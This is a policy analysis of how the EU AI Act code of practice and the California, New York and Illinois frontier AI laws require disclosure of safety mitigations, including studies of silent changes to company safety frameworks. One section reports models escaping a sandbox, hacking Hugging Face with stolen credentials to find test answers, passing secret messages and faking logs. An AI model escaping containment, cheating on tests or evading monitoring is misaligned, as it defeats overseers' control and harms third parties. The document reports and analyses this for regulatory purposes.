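Annex XI of the AI Act mentions "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning", but the awkward grammar leaves some doubt about whether developers must describe the adaptations themselves. The code's Measure 10.1 covers architecture, software components and evaluations much as the annex does, but it lists "the safety mitigations implemented" instead of model adaptations.

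Measure 10.1 requires more in some respects. It covers input and output filters, monitoring and access limits, which are not adaptations of the model. It also omits the phrase "where applicable", so developers have less room to argue that the requirement does not apply to them.

However, a lot of fine-tuning is not a safety mitigation. A company might reward a programming agent for finishing long tasks, and the agent might learn to ignore restrictions that slow it down. That training affects safety, and Annex XI mentions all kinds of fine-tuning, but the company would have no reason to list the training as a mitigation under Measure 10.1. The Model Report would cover it only in the high-level description of the training method.

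For refusal training, the two texts probably require about the same amount of disclosure. Measure 5.1 treats fine-tuning a model to refuse as a mitigation, and it is hard to describe fine-tuning in detail without describing the training data and what the company rewarded. A developer could still argue that explaining what the model refuses, and how reliably, meets the requirement. The code does not define "detailed", so in practice the AI Office would have to decide whether such an explanation is enough.

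Signatories are still bound by the Act, so the code's narrower wording does not exempt them from Annex XI. The AI Office can request their Annex XI documentation under Article 91, and it has good reason to, because the code's Model Documentation Form has no separate field for alignment and Measure 10.1 covers alignment only where it serves as a safety mitigation. An official who read only the form and the documentation required by Measure 10.1 could miss training that made a model more dangerous.

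### What signatories have published

Measure 10.2 provides for public summaries of the safety framework and the Model Reports. OpenAI presents its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, as the summary of its framework under the code. The document is also OpenAI's safety framework under California's SB 53.

The framework's two-paragraph section on safety mitigations shows that OpenAI has a process for deciding on them, but gives very little detail about the mitigations themselves. OpenAI writes that it adapts its mitigations to a model's capabilities and does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high. The section mentions classifiers, automated detection and human review, but only as ways to find out whether a model needs further safeguards. It does not mention refusal training or data filtering.

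The section on security is more specific. OpenAI lists encryption, multi-factor authentication and background screening of staff, and states that it runs models in sandboxes, which are isolated environments with outgoing connections restricted by default. But it does not explain when it relaxes those restrictions or how effective they are. Outsiders have had more reason to ask about both since the Hugging Face intrusion.

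OpenAI treats the Model Report and California's transparency report for an individual model as the same document, and publishes details of its assessments in system cards or other reports. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (November 2025), on a programming model, lists mitigations by kind. OpenAI gave the model specialised training on harmful tasks and on prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads. It also ran the model in a sandbox and let users configure its internet access. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections on training, threat modelling and safeguards.

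OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) also connects the company's work on the code with its Model Spec, a public document on how it wants its models to behave. The Model Spec overlaps with the specification that Measure 7.1 requires. It can show the public what OpenAI wants a model to refuse, but it is not evidence that the training worked.

Google, by contrast, has not written a separate framework for regulators, as the newsletter frontierrisk points out in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Google DeepMind publishes safety reports on individual models under its own framework, and says these contain its full evaluation results and mitigation plans. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the use of AI to speed up AI research, and takes an exploratory approach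 to misalignment. These subjects largely match the four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Because Google publishes one report per model, its format is closer to the code's than OpenAI's framework is.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53, and frontierrisk describes it as a response to the EU rules too. According to Anthropic, the framework covers weapons, cyberattacks, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and sets out tiers for judging a model's capabilities. Anthropic's system cards contain far more on individual models, but outsiders cannot check all of it. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, partly because some depended on Anthropic's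 internal testing software and on settings unavailable to the public. It notes that such practices are common in the industry. The AI Office is better placed to check Anthropic's claims, because Measure 7.3 entitles it to samples of the model's answers.

A company can also sign the code and still tell the public very little. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* quotes Mistral as saying that it keeps "the training logic for models and the datasets used in training" proprietary. If Mistral has a model with systemic risk, it must give the AI Office at least an outline of both.

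System cards and Google's safety reports may also serve as summaries of Model Reports, since Measure 10.2 does not require a particular title or format. Because the full report is confidential, even a reader who knew a document was meant as a summary could not tell how much the developer had removed.

### The four questions at each depth

The virology chatbot shows how much each reader could learn. Suppose the company trained it to refuse dangerous requests and added a filter that blocks instructions for growing viruses.

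If the company publishes a summary, it should show that the company addressed the risk of biological weapons and that it used refusal training and an output filter. The company might also report that tests showed a low remaining risk, but the code does not require it to publish a figure for how well either mitigation works or to explain how it built them. If the company decides that no summary is necessary, the public learns nothing from the model report.

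The Model Report should show the AI Office every mitigation and the risk each one addresses. It should also provide good evidence of how well the mitigations work, since it includes test results, sample answers, known limitations and a comparison with the model at its most capable. But it may contain little about how the company built the mitigations. For example, the company could write only that it fine-tuned the chatbot on refusals checked by biologists.

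Construction details are most likely to appear in the detailed description under Measure 10.1. The company's record of key decisions might also explain why it allowed one question about vaccines and blocked another. Whether officials get this information depends on what they request and whether they accept a vague answer. The Commission's public description of its August requests did not mention alignment training, so the AI Office may not yet have asked any signatory how it trained a model to refuse.

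## What California, New York and Illinois require

Developers give most of the detail required by the EU rules to a regulator in confidence, while California relies more on what developers publish. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025, and New York and Illinois followed with similar laws.

SB 53 covers frontier models, which are general models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Every developer of such a model has some basic duties, and large developers have several more. A developer is large if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The table lists the documents developers must produce, based on the full text of the law in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Two of the documents go to California's Office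 of Emergency Services (OES).

| Document | Who must write it | Who can read it | Required content on mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Anyone | How the company approaches applying mitigations and reviewing whether they are adequate |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with extra summaries from large ones | Anyone | From large developers, a summary of "other steps taken" under the framework |
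| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | OES | None specified |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | OES | None specified |

SB 53 does not require developers to explain how they built a mitigation. It has no equivalent of the EU's Annex XI, which at least mentions "alignment and fine-tuning".

### The safety framework

A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework has to describe how the company "approaches" ten matters:

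1. building recognised standards and industry best practice into the framework
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them
3. applying mitigations based on the results
4. reviewing the assessments and the adequacy of the mitigations before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house
5. using third parties to assess the risks and how well the mitigations work
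6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models from theft and tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out these processes
10. managing risks from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets round oversight

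A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The law does not cover smaller harms, such as a chatbot giving one person dangerous medical advice.

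Mitigations appear in items 3, 4 and 5, but the word "approaches" lets a company answer in general terms. Suppose the developer of a chatbot with advanced knowledge of virology writes, "When a model crosses our biology threshold, we apply safeguards in proportion to the risk, and senior staff review them before release." This describes an approach to applying and reviewing mitigations without saying whether they are refusal training, output filters or something else. Under item 5, a company can likewise explain how it uses outside testers without publishing what they found.

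An analysis for a California Assembly committee confirms that the law prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures. Developers must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, but they choose how much to write. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the law dropped several requirements from SB 1047, an earlier bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to disclose testing, undergo annual audits and put safety protocols in place before training begins.

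*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, says California has yet to settle how detailed frameworks should be. The law gives no agency the power to write rules on the subject, so settling it would require the attorney general to sue a company over a vague framework or the legislature to amend the law.

The framework is more useful for following changes in a company's promises. Large developers must review it every year and publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days of any material change. If a company raised the threshold at which it adds biological safeguards, the public would see the change and the stated reason.

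### The transparency report

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report contains the company's website, a way to contact the company, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use.

Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, and "other steps taken to fulfill the requirements of the frontier AI framework". The last item is the closest SB 53 comes to requiring information about a particular model's mitigations. How much developers must disclose under it depends on what their frameworks promise. If the virology company's framework promises an output filter for any model above its biology threshold, the report should mention the filter,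 but if it promises only "appropriate safeguards", a sentence saying the company applied them may be enough.

The results could also show how well the mitigations work if the company tested the model with and without them. But the law requires only a summary and does not specify any measurements. The EU's Model Report, by contrast, must include such a comparison.

A company can include all this in a system card, so SB 53 does not have to result in a new document. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were publishing system cards or similar reports before the law existed, so the main change for them is that some of the contents are now compulsory. The law encourages, but does not require, developers to match or exceed industry best practice in these reports.

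SB 53 does not require a transparency report for a model that stays inside the company, because the report is tied to deployment. The law defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving a third party the model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment.

### What the state receives in confidence

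Every three months, a large developer must send OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The developer can set another reasonable schedule if it notifies OES in writing. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a confidential portal for these summaries and for incident reports, and SB 53 exempts both from the state's public records law.

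This gives California information that the EU may not get, since it is unclear how far the AI Act covers a model that only its developer uses. But the summary is about risks, so a company could report that its best coding model might sabotage other AI systems, and that it judged the chance to be low, without describing how it trains or monitors the model. SB 53 does not let OES request the full assessment, and it does not require companies to send the office an unredacted framework or a detailed report on each model. The AI Office receives both from companies that sign the EU code.

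Frontier developers must also report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report to OES must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. Unlike the EU code, California's law does not require developers to analyse the causes or identify the mitigation that failed. From January 2027, OES must produce an annual report with anonymous totals for the incidents it has reviewed.

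### What happens if a company breaks its word

SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also must not mislead anyone about whether it follows its own framework. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable at the time.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that makes false statements, fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. The penalty clause does not cover smaller frontier developers, even though they must publish basic transparency reports and report incidents.

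The duty to follow the framework makes a voluntary promise legally binding. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has already used it to accuse OpenAI of breaking the law with its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the violation would be especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is", since a company only has to choose its own safety plan, be honest about it and follow it.

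This duty also gives companies a reason to write less. A developer that promised to train every model on 50,000 examples of refusals in 40 languages would break the law if it used 30,000 for the next one, even if the new method worked better. It would be much harder to show that a developer had broken a promise of "robust safeguards." Companies can avoid some of this risk by putting such details in the system card for one model, which describes what they did for that model without committing them to do it again. But every detail they include must be accurate, which is another reason to leave details out.

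The states' fines are small for companies of this size. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of annual turnover, would be $300 million for a developer with $10 billion in revenue. When Newsom signed SB 53, Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, called its penalties relatively weak even compared with the EU's. Reputation may matter more than fines to a company that markets its models as safe.

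### Which models count

The threshold of 10^26 operations covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a developer cannot stay below it by splitting the work into stages. This threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. A company that has signed the EU code would therefore need to write a Model Report for a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, but would not need to publish a transparency report for it in California.

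Some of the most capable models may fall into this gap. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 training operations. If his count includes everything that SB 53 counts, those models are probably not frontier models under the law. Anthropic would then have no duty under it to publish transparency reports on them, or to report incidents that involved only them. This is an inference from the law's wording, and a regulator who saw the figures might disagree.

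Anthropic would probably still be covered. Kaplan wrote that "most" of the models were below the threshold, which suggests at least one was above it. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training one such model. Anthropic would still need a framework, but SB 53 requires the framework to apply only to its frontier models. Anthropic publishes system cards for other models too, and on this reading many of those cards are voluntary.

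Outsiders would find it hard to check any of this. Developers seldom publish their training compute, and Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Anthropic's models have typically been too high. A journalist who noticed a missing transparency report could not easily tell whether the company had broken the law or the model had used too little compute to require one.

The revenue test matters most for start-ups. A start-up with $100 million in revenue could train a model above the threshold, perhaps with investors' money, and would have to publish only the basic report. If a much larger company controlled it, that company's revenue would count too.

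California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update these definitions. SB 53 requires the department to consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that only the legislature can adopt the changes, because legislators removed a clause from an earlier draft that would have let the attorney general adopt them.

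### Why OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face intrusion

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI's models broke out of a sandbox in the summer of 2026, during an internal test of how well they could hack. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks, and the sandbox's only outside connection was a service that fetches software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face with stolen credentials, apparently to look for the test's answers.

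OpenAI made this public itself. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
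- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk"

OpenAI clearly lost control of its models, but nobody was hurt. The models attacked another company's servers rather than stealing OpenAI's weights, and no reported damage came close to $1 billion.

The clause on deception is harder to rule out. It excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", which means a test designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. KQED reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the wording is narrower than that. The exclusion also does not apply to the other kinds of incident. If a model had escaped from the same test and shut down a hospital's ventilators,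 OpenAI would have had to report any resulting deaths.

There is also some evidence of deception. Mission Local, citing an investigation by METR, reports that the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log looks like a way to subvert monitoring. METR's findings came out in late August, after Snow had spoken, so his answer may not reflect them.

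The remaining question is whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, a standard that SB 53 does not define. OES could argue that breaking into one company to cheat on a test is far less serious than causing mass casualties. A critic could reply that an unsupervised cyberattack is one of the dangers the law lists, and that hundreds of agents had just carried one out. Either reading is possible, but the OES view has prevailed so far. An OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law is not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. The EU has a lower threshold for reporting, and Herbosch thinks the same intrusion was reportable there.

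Even a report under SB 53 would have contained only a short statement of what happened, and OpenAI's blog post probably told the public more. The gap matters more for incidents that companies decide not to announce, because California would have no record of them.

### California's plans to tighten the law

At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee on privacy and consumer protection, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Eleven days later, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026), OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law by covering frontier models during training and evaluation, and by requiring developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It proposed defining these narrowly, as behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose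 that organisation's confidential information. This definition would cover the Hugging Face intrusion, but perhaps not a model that damaged only its own developer's systems.

The request came in the last days of the legislative session, and California used its investigative powers instead. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation of OpenAI in September. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that Bonta served the company a subpoena at the start of October for more details about its models' security and the risks they pose. Such a subpoena can obtain documents that SB 53 doesn't require a company to write or send, but Bonta can use it only as part of an investigation.

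On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law by mid-November. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026), he wanted proposals on outside evaluations, independent checks of safety frameworks, a "kill switch" and reporting of "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The bill he vetoed in 2024 had included audits and a kill switch. Two laws he had signed in 2026 set standards for outside auditors and evaluators but did not require developers to hire one.

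The agencies published their recommendations on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the main ones. The state would set baseline safety standards itself, and independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would report more kinds of incident. The state could also order an emergency shutdown or cap the use of AI to design its successors.

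Testing during training would let outsiders see much more of how developers build their mitigations than SB 53 does. The legislation would determine whether they could share what they saw. None of the listed proposals directly requires developers to describe their training methods, although the baseline standards might.

These are still plans. According to Wolffe's *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (2026), Newsom said on 1 December that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations. He planned an executive order the following week so that agencies could prepare before the bills pass. A new legislature is due to be sworn in on 7 December, and any special session will probably be up to the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra. Becerra has called the recommendations "a starting point" and promised "full incident reporting" and independent verification.

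### New York's shorter deadline and new office

According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the three state laws share a core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The report argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. New York and Illinois both kept this approach and added to it in different ways.

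New York's legislature first passed a bill stricter than SB 53 in several respects. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, that version banned releasing models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and set fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. It also required audits, but lawmakers "quietly stripped" that requirement after months of negotiations heavily influenced by the industry, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and an overhaul brought its text close to California's.

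New York's law differs from California's in two ways that matter for disclosure. It gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a safety incident, and it adds an oversight office. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) treats the office as New York's particular contribution to a coordinated set of laws. The office could compare frameworks and press companies on vague passages, work that SB 53 does not assign to anyone in California. The shorter deadline is less helpful for learning about mitigations, since a company may not know after three days why its safeguards failed.

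Many summaries of New York's law describe the version before the overhaul. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) lists a requirement that a model cost more than $100 million in computing, and a threshold of 100 casualties instead of 50. These figures may be out of date, because the spending test was in the original bill.

### Illinois and the annual audit

The Illinois legislature passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, with almost no opposition, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. It uses California's thresholds for computing power, revenue and casualties, and New York's 72-hour deadline. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

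The Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, but developers do not need a framework or an audit until January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In the first year, large developers mainly have to file a statement that identifies the company and its contacts but does not describe its safety methods. The framework will add little new information about companies that already publish one in California.

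Under the new audit requirement, a large developer must hire an independent auditor each year with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law and whether its internal controls are good enough to ensure that it does. The audit report must state whether the developer substantially complied, explain every deviation and recommend improvements. Levi and colleagues add that the developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy with a summary, and must also send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

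An auditor may well see details of how a model was built. To check a developer's promise that every new model is trained to refuse requests for help with biological weapons, the auditor could ask for the training data and run records. The published audit report would then give the public some independent evidence that the training took place, which a framework or system card alone cannot provide.

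The audit measures a company only against its own commitments. If the framework promises only safeguards "appropriate to the risk", the auditor has little to test, and a company can pass with a weak filter as long as it truthfully said it uses a filter. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois approach to federal securities law because the state requires companies to disclose and leaves the public to judge the disclosures. This works for shares partly because accountants have agreed on what a balance sheet must contain, but there is no such agreement yet for descriptions of refusal training.

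### Federal pre-emption

A federal law could override (pre-empt) all three state laws, but Congress has not passed one. The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI on their own, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes active federal opposition to state rules on frontier models. Illinois passed its law despite this opposition, and lawmakers in Michigan and Massachusetts have introduced bills. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes a de facto national framework emerging from state laws.

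Some developers want Congress to adopt that framework and then exclude the states. In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for writing the three state laws into federal law and then pre-empting them, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism". Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told the Guardian in August that he expected a chance for a national law in early 2027, when a new Congress arrives.

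In the same week as the blueprint, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that its provisions on frontier models closely follow the state laws in requiring frameworks, transparency reports and incident reporting, but set fines of up to $1 million a day. A federal law like this would make it much more expensive for developers to break their promises, but it would probably reveal no more about how they build their mitigations, because it would rely on the same kinds of document.

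SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. OES can also accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard if that standard is at least roughly as strict as California's. A developer that chose this route and then broke the federal standard would also break California law.

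## What the published documents have revealed so far

Researchers have scored companies' published safety frameworks and tracked how they change. They found many vague promises, and many changes that the companies never clearly announced. System cards on individual models contain much more detail, but they describe a model's capabilities better than the methods its developer used to make it safer.

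### How specific the frameworks are

In December 2025, researchers from SaferAI, a group that had rated AI companies before, published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria include whether a company states how much risk it will accept and whether it has an executive in charge of risk. The researchers published each of the 780 scores with supporting quotations and their reasoning, so readers can check their judgements.

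Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, without having to invent anything.

| Area | Median score | Score for matching the best company on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
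| Mitigating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance, such as audits and board oversight | 20% | 75% |

Companies tended to promise that they would develop suitable mitigations, without specifying them in advance. For the risk of losing control of a model, most described open research questions. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms.

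A low score does not show that a company is careless. The study checked whether written commitments were present, not how good they were, and those commitments may not match what the company does. The benchmark is also demanding, since aviation has had decades to develop its practices. A company with excellent refusal training could score badly because its framework never mentions that training, but an outsider with only the framework could not tell that company from one with poor refusal training.

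Many of the scores are now out of date. The list of documents that Zhu (2026) compiled for *Silent Revision* shows that six companies have issued new versions since the study: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI. Anthropic's score may have changed the most. When it moved to version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it materially changed 60 commitments, weakening, removing or relocating 56 and strengthening four. It also added 26 commitments, so its score could have moved in either direction.

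### Changes that companies did not announce

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, wanted to know how many such changes a reader could learn about from the company's own account of a revision, whether a changelog, a blog post or a marked-up copy of the text.

Zhu collected every public version of the twelve companies' frameworks that was still available and compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, from seven companies. Zhu looked for each older commitment's counterpart in the newer version, then for commitments that appeared only in the newer version. This produced 710 commitments. A change counted as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how binding it was (such as replacing "will" with "may"), what the company would disclose or what would follow from a test result. Edits such as renumbering a section did not count.

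Companies published an account of eight of the twelve revisions, and these eight contained 392 material changes. Zhu sorted them into three groups.

| Group | What the company's account contains | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | What changed, and in which direction | Meta's changelog states that its response to a high-risk model changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" | 140 |
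| Partly announced | The subject of the change, but not its substance or direction | Microsoft went from discussing improvements to its framework every six months to at least every twelve; its changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence" | 134 |
| Silent | Nothing that identifies the change | OpenAI replaced a promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" with a discretionary clause on outside evaluation; its twelve-item changelog omits this | 118 |

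Zhu then calculated what share of the changes a reader would miss. The lenient rate counts only the silent changes, while the strict rate also counts the partly announced ones:

- Lenient rate: 118 ÷ 392 = 30%
- Strict rate: (134 + 118) ÷ 392 = 252 ÷ 392 = 64%

Someone who read only the companies' accounts would therefore have had no hint of three in ten of the changes. For another third, they would have known roughly where the change was, but not what it was.

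xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them, so Zhu could not calculate a rate. In one, xAI dropped a numerical limit on how often a model could be dishonest in a test called MASK and substituted a general statement about acceptable risk.

Excluding new commitments, 75% of the material changes to the frameworks across all twelve pairs weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Under the strict measure, companies failed to fully announce 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. Under the lenient measure, the figures are nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. Companies apparently mention both kinds of change about equally often, but describe the first kind more vaguely.

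Google DeepMind made its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research less specific between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework. Version 2.0 described progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Version 3.0 dropped the example and the dates and referred only to "historical rates", which makes it harder to tell when a model has crossed the threshold. In its announcement, the company described its thresholds as "sharpened". Zhu does not infer that companies hide such changes deliberately, since the people who write changelogs may care more about what they have added.

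Companies did not fully announce 71% of the changes to their commitments about mitigations, a rate similar to that for other commitments. This figure is based on only 34 changes and excludes mitigations that a framework ties to a particular test result.

### How far to trust the figures

Zhu relied heavily on AI to sort each change into a group. A Claude model assisted with the first pass, and Claude models also ran the reliability checks. Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually, then re-examined every row that a later run classified differently. No other person classified the changes independently. Zhu had also written the rules and had a hypothesis about the results, and some of the revisions Claude classified were to the framework of its own developer, Anthropic.

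The models' ratings agreed well with Zhu's on whether a change was material and whether it weakened a commitment, but less well on whether the company had announced it. On a sample of fifty commitments, two further Claude models scored 0.59 and 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement. Both scores are below the 0.667 usually required for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were about whether an announcement was full or partial.

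The lenient rate is less stable than the strict rate. After Zhu re-examined the disputed rows, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Under the strict measure, weakenings were harder to spot than strengthenings both before and after the re-examination, which makes that finding more convincing than the exact percentages.

The rates also depend on the unit of counting. If a company loosens ten commitments in one section and covers them all with one vague line, Zhu counts ten changes that a reader would miss. Counting by section instead lowers the strict rate to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. A reader would still miss a lot at either rate. Nobody has measured other industries in the same way, so it is unclear whether AI companies are unusual.

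Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to justify material changes to their frameworks. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before that date and 67% for the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law's effect, but it is not surprising that the rate did not fall, because a company can justify a revision in general terms without listing what it changed. Zhu therefore proposes requiring a list.

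### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A published framework can still help outsiders catch a broken promise if they can agree on what the company promised. An early dispute under SB 53 centered on what a company's framework had committed it to.

OpenAI released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework requires special safeguards for such models, meant to prevent them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do.

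The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards, and so had broken both its own framework and SB 53.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's system card. According to the card, the safeguards are necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI considered the safeguards unnecessary because it believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It based that belief on indirect tests and the views of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

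Critics disputed both parts of the reply. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so OpenAI could not be sure the new one lacked autonomy. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

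The last argument is the most persuasive. If a company can settle what its framework means in the same document that announces a model, the framework does little to constrain that release. OpenAI's reading may be what it intended all along, but outsiders could not have known this beforehand. OpenAI put the clarification in a system card, so someone who followed only the framework's changelog would have missed it. Zhu's study would not have counted it either, since it leaves out system cards.

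It is unclear whether any regulator took up the complaint. In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. The attorney general opened an investigation in September, but public descriptions of it do not mention this dispute.

### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic handles the risk of breaking its own promises differently, by keeping its legal commitments in a separate document. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, published on 19 December 2025, is its official response to SB 53 and other regulations. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) describes Anthropic as the first major AI company to detail how it would comply with SB 53. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, remains voluntary, and the company describes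 it as its view of best practice, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" legal requirements.

California could fine Anthropic for breaking a promise in its compliance framework, but would probably have a case over the same promise in the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy only if Anthropic had also misled people about it. Keeping the documents separate lets Anthropic be ambitious in the voluntary one with less legal risk, but readers have to check which document contains a promise.

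Zhu found a commitment that moved from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy to its compliance framework. The policy used to set out plans for auditing the company's security, including independent checks of its risk assessments, sampling to see whether controls worked, and tests by renowned attackers. Version 3.0 dropped these plans. Zhu matched them to a passage in the compliance framework where Anthropic states that it regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed. This commitment is easier to enforce but much less specific. Anthropic did not connect the two passages when it explained the revision.

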